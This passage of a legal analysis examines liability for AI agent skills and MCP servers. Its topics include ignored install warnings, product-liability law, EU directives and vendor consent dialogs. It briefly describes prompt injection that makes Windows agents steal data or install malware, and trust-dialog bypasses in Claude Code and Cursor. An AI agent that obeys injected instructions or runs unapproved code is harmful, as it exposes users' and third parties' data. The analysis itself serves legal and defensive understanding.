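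The customers in the example could similarly argue that the maker of the agent software should have kept new skills off the network unless the developer granted access. They would have to prove that this was practical. According to *Restatement Third, Torts*, most design claims require the injured person to show that a reasonable safer design was available at the time of sale. Swift's sandbox for plugins would be useful evidence of this. A complaint summariser can work without sending text to its author, so the argument is fairly strong here. It would be weaker for a skill whose purpose is to publish text online.

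Makers also can't easily claim that they didn't expect users to ignore a warning. Foreseeable misuse includes ignoring warnings, as In Compliance Magazine discusses, and decades of research on click-through make this very easy to foresee.

### The presumption that people heed warnings

Comment j also allowed a seller to assume that people would read and heed its warning. Many states later applied the same assumption in favor of injured people. If the seller gave no adequate warning, the court presumes that the injured person would have heeded one, unless the seller produces evidence that they wouldn't have. Some states reject this presumption.

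The presumption is doubtful as a description of behaviour, given how often students in the app store experiment ignored a rule they knew. But it mainly determines who has to prove what, and it exists because people can't easily prove how they would have reacted to a message they never saw.

Installers could give sellers unusually good evidence on this point. If the shop's developer had continued past 40 earlier Fails, a registry accused of giving a vague warning could argue that a clearer one wouldn't have helped. But those 40 clicks could also support a design claim against the registry, by showing that it had reason to know its warnings weren't working.

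### Warnings that pass through someone else

The shop's customers never visit the registry, so a warning can protect them only if the developer acts on it. American law sometimes lets a supplier warn a trained intermediary instead of the person at risk. In the best-known example, a drug company warns doctors, who then decide what to prescribe. For other dangerous goods, courts have built on section 388, a rule about suppliers' negligence. The law firm Hanson Bridgett traces the rule to the first Restatement of 1934.

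The supplier can't assume that the intermediary will pass on the warning. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court required a supplier to show that it had actually and reasonably relied on the intermediary to do so. A registry could more plausibly rely on a company's security team than on a hobbyist. It would have trouble showing reasonable reliance if the only reader was a coding agent, which may not pass the warning on.

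An employer might not be able to blame the agent for losing the message. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm and whether they were at fault.

### Whether a free skill is a product

The law is unsettled on whether these product rules cover skills. The Restatement (Third) defines a product mainly as tangible property, but leaves room for other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers relied on it and fell seriously ill. The court suggested that software that fails to do its job might be different. A skill resembles both the guide and software, because it can consist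 entirely of ordinary prose and still direct what a program does.

Courts have begun to apply product liability law to AI software. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling in one case, so other courts may disagree.

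American product liability law can apply to free products. It covers businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, which can include a company that gives something away to promote its paid service. A hobbyist who publishes a skill is much less likely to be covered, though someone could still sue them for negligence or deliberate theft. Many free skills come with licences that offer them "as is", but customers whose data leaked never agreed to those licences.

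Product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, so it fits a data leak poorly. The shop's customers would more likely sue the shop for negligence or under a privacy law. A registry could invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many claims about material that others supply. That protection is less certain for labels the registry writes itself, such as a misleading "Verified" badge.

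### The EU's new product liability rules

European law is clearer about software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. An injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules, although an update that substantially changes a product's risks can bring it under the new ones.

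Under the directive, courts consider a product's labels and instructions when assessing its safety, but a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, including mistakes by a machine operator who loses concentration. A lawyer could compare that operator to a developer who has already answered dozens of approval prompts that day.

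Contracts can't exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person. A box marked "I accept all risks" therefore doesn't stop a claim, but a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault for clicking past a warning. For example, if a hobbyist installs a skill despite a specific warning that it may delete files, and it destroys the family photos, a court could reduce the hobbyist's compensation. If the photos belonged to the hobbyist's adult sister, the hobbyist's click normally wouldn't reduce her compensation.

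The leak at the online shop mostly falls outside the directive. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. Data leaks, privacy violations and purely financial losses aren't covered on their own, and companies can't claim for their own damage. The customers would rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which requires the shop to protect personal data and can entitle them to compensation. An ignored Fail would make it harder for the shop to show that its security was adequate.

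Even for damage that the directive does cover, several parties may escape:

- **The skill's author** is exempt if the skill is free, open-source and developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting it in an open repository doesn't by itself make it commercial. Charging for it does, and so does taking personal data in return, unless the author uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability.
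- **The maker of the agent software** isn't responsible for a skill merely because the agent can load it. It may be if it authorises the skill's integration or presents the skill as part of its own product. If it builds a free skill into a commercial product, it answers for the skill's defects.
- **The registry** can be liable as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on a skill. Otherwise, a platform where consumers buy from traders is liable only if it gives the impression that it is the supplier, or controls the supplier, and then fails to identify a responsible company within a month of a request.

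The directive excludes information, such as e-books and mere source code, from its definition of a product. A court would have to decide whether a skill written in plain English is information or software.

Auditors also face some legal risk. When a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, courts must consider whether it failed to do so. Missing one malicious skill wouldn't necessarily make a scanner defective, since no scanner catches everything. But the public may expect more from a scanner whose badge promises safety than from one whose badge says "no known malware found".

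The directive may also discourage companies from testing whether their warnings work. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. An internal experiment showing that nobody heeds a warning could be very damaging. A company that never ran one has no such result to disclose, though it also has no evidence that its warning worked.

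Lawmakers have not agreed on broader liability rules. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough.

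### When a scan gives the registry knowledge

European registries also have to consider the Digital Services Act. It protects a service that merely hosts other people's material, if the service doesn't know the material is illegal or acts quickly once it does. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended AI Act leaves this protection unchanged.

A registry doesn't lose the protection just by scanning skills voluntarily. But if a scan finds that a skill steals passwords, the registry may then know enough to be legally required to remove it. Hiding such a skill but still letting people install it, as skills.sh does, could be hard to defend if the flag is right. An automated verdict may not count as knowledge, though, especially if the scanner is often wrong.

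### Duties to inform users

Two other EU laws require companies to give users information. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks, and amendments in 2026 postponed some of its deadlines.

| Date | Law | What starts to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | Most rules, including the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system |
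| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | Rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Most remaining duties, including information for users |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | Rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws |

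The AI Act dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For the Cyber Resilience Act, the September date comes from the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026), and the later date comes from Fermigier's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to send the authorities a first report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 hours. These reports don't go to someone about to install a skill. The duty to give users instructions, which applies later, is closer to an install-time warning. According to *Provide instructions and information to users (Annex II)*, the instructions must explain how to use the product safely, how to get updates, when support ends and how to report a vulnerability. The Act also requires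 products to be secure by default, so instructions don't replace a safe starting configuration.

Many skills will escape these duties. Fermigier explains that the Act doesn't cover web services, and that guidance from July 2026 exempts individual contributors and projects that make no money. Under that guidance, which isn't binding, a hobbyist's skill may legally come with no security information.

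Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must give the organisations that use them instructions covering known risks, and those organisations must follow the instructions. An instruction such as "do not install unreviewed skills" could therefore move some responsibility to an employer. Most coding agents aren't high-risk systems, but an agent that ranks job applicants may be. The Act's notice that a user is dealing with an AI system is less relevant, because it contains no information about individual skills.

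### Microsoft's notice about agents in Windows

In late 2025, Microsoft began testing agents that can use a Windows computer's apps and files. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) warned that malicious text in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and make it steal data or install malware. Microsoft advised people to read the information and understand the security implications of enabling an agent.

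An earlier version, quoted by the Linux news site It's FOSS, put the responsibility more bluntly on the user. It advised people to enable the feature only "if you understand the security implications". It's FOSS objected that Microsoft was shipping something attackers could trick into installing malware. PC Gamer's *Microsoft confirms that its new AI agent in Windows 11 hallucinates* was also sceptical, although it welcomed the decision to leave the features off by default. TechRadar's *I get why some people are suddenly freaking out about AI agents* was milder, arguing that Microsoft had built the system with these threats in mind.

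The notice calls for an understanding that even the technically experienced participants in the mock MCP registry study mostly lacked. The person who accepts the notice may also not be the person harmed. Only an administrator can enable the features, but once enabled, they apply to everyone who uses the computer, including people who never saw the warning.

Besides warning users, Microsoft gives each agent its own account and a separate workspace. In the first version, enabling the setting gave agents access to six common folders, including Documents and Pictures. By December 2025, test versions asked users before sharing those folders and let them choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent. MCP servers in Windows' own registry also ran inside the separate workspace by default. Unlike a disclaimer, these changes reduce the harm a mistaken click can cause.

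### Marketplace notices and trust dialogs

Registries also leave part of the review to users. ClawHub's older pages, for example, advised people to inspect a skill's scripts themselves. This is more reasonable if the registry has already done the checks it can do better than its users. Song and colleagues uploaded a test server to three popular MCP marketplaces, and all three accepted it without resistance. The server was harmless and documented as such, so the test doesn't show that the marketplaces would accept real malware. Still, the researchers described the marketplaces' checks as rudimentary and concluded from interviews that nobody was clearly responsible for agent security.

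Trust dialogs raise the narrower question of what the user agreed to. A coding tool's maker may treat everything a project does after the user clicks "trust" as the user's decision. In 2025, for example, Anthropic fixed a flaw that could let Claude Code run a project's code before the user had accepted the trust dialog. The fix restored the requirement that the user accept first, but it didn't help someone who accepted without knowing what the project contained.

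Another dispute concerned how long consent lasts. In 2025, the security company Check Point reported that Cursor tied a user's approval of an MCP server to the server's name. Someone with access to a shared project could get a harmless command approved and later replace it with a malicious one, which Cursor would run without asking again. Since version 1.3, Cursor has required a new approval for any change to the configuration.

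These decisions define what a vendor considers a security flaw, but a court could take a different view. A developer who clicks "trust" to read a project's code hasn't obviously agreed to let that code copy passwords. Consent also can't cover other people's rights, so the shop's developer can accept a risk to their own files but can't waive the customers' privacy claims.

### Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65 makes leaving out a warning much more expensive than adding one. The law, which voters approved in 1986, requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state has listed as causing cancer or reproductive harm. Penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, and private plaintiffs can sue and keep a quarter of the penalty.

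An unnecessary label usually costs little. A company that sees a 1% chance of a $100,000 bill can justify spending up to $1,000 on a label to avoid it, whether or not anyone reads the label. Warnings have therefore become so common in California that they do little to separate serious risks from trivial ones. In 2018, a Los Angeles judge ruled against coffee sellers who hadn't warned about acrylamide, a chemical that forms during roasting. The state exempted coffee the following year because it found no significant cancer risk.

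Yet the law has also made products safer. Businesses don't need a warning if exposure stays below certain levels, which gives them a reason to remove the chemical. In 2008, several makers of crisps and chips settled a case with the state by agreeing to reduce acrylamide. Such changes also protect people in other states if the company sells the same product there. Lawsuits and the cost of settling them probably account for much of this effect, so a label without enforcement might achieve less.

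Skill auditors have a similar incentive to warn too much. A registry could get more of Proposition 65's benefits by telling authors exactly what would remove the flag, such as dropping a network permission. As with chemicals, an author might replace the flagged feature with something equally dangerous that the scanner doesn't check.

California has also had to make its labels more specific. Its older short-form warning didn't have to name any chemical, so businesses could put the same sentence on almost anything. Under rules that took effect in 2025, short warnings must name at least one chemical, though businesses have until 2028 to switch.

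### Signs that a warning mainly moves liability

A company's motives are hard to prove, but outsiders can observe how it uses a warning. Three signs suggest that the warning is mainly meant to create a record: the company offers no safer option beside it, doesn't measure its effect, and uses the same text for every item.

| Warning | Safer option | Text specific to the item | Measurement of its effect |
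|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's certificate warning | A prominent button for going back | Partly; it names the type of error | Published randomised experiments |
| Audit results on skills.sh | Cancel the installation | Yes, in the detailed findings | No figures in Vercel's announcement |
| Consent dialog for a local MCP server | Cancel; the rules recommend a sandbox but don't require one | The command is specific, but the danger message needn't be | Left to each application |
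| Microsoft's notice on agents | Leave the features off, or limit each agent's access | No | No figures in the notice |

None of these signs is conclusive. A small registry may lack the staff to run experiments, and a large company may keep its results private. Identical text can be appropriate when every item carries the same risk. A warning can also protect both users and the company, as Chrome's presumably does.

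The company's response to bad results is more revealing. Suppose its records show that 95% of developers continue past a serious and accurate warning without changing anything. If the company wants to prevent harm, it could try measures such as a container, narrower permissions or a block. If it instead leaves the warning as it is and keeps a careful log of who clicked "accept", it gains little from the warning beyond that record.
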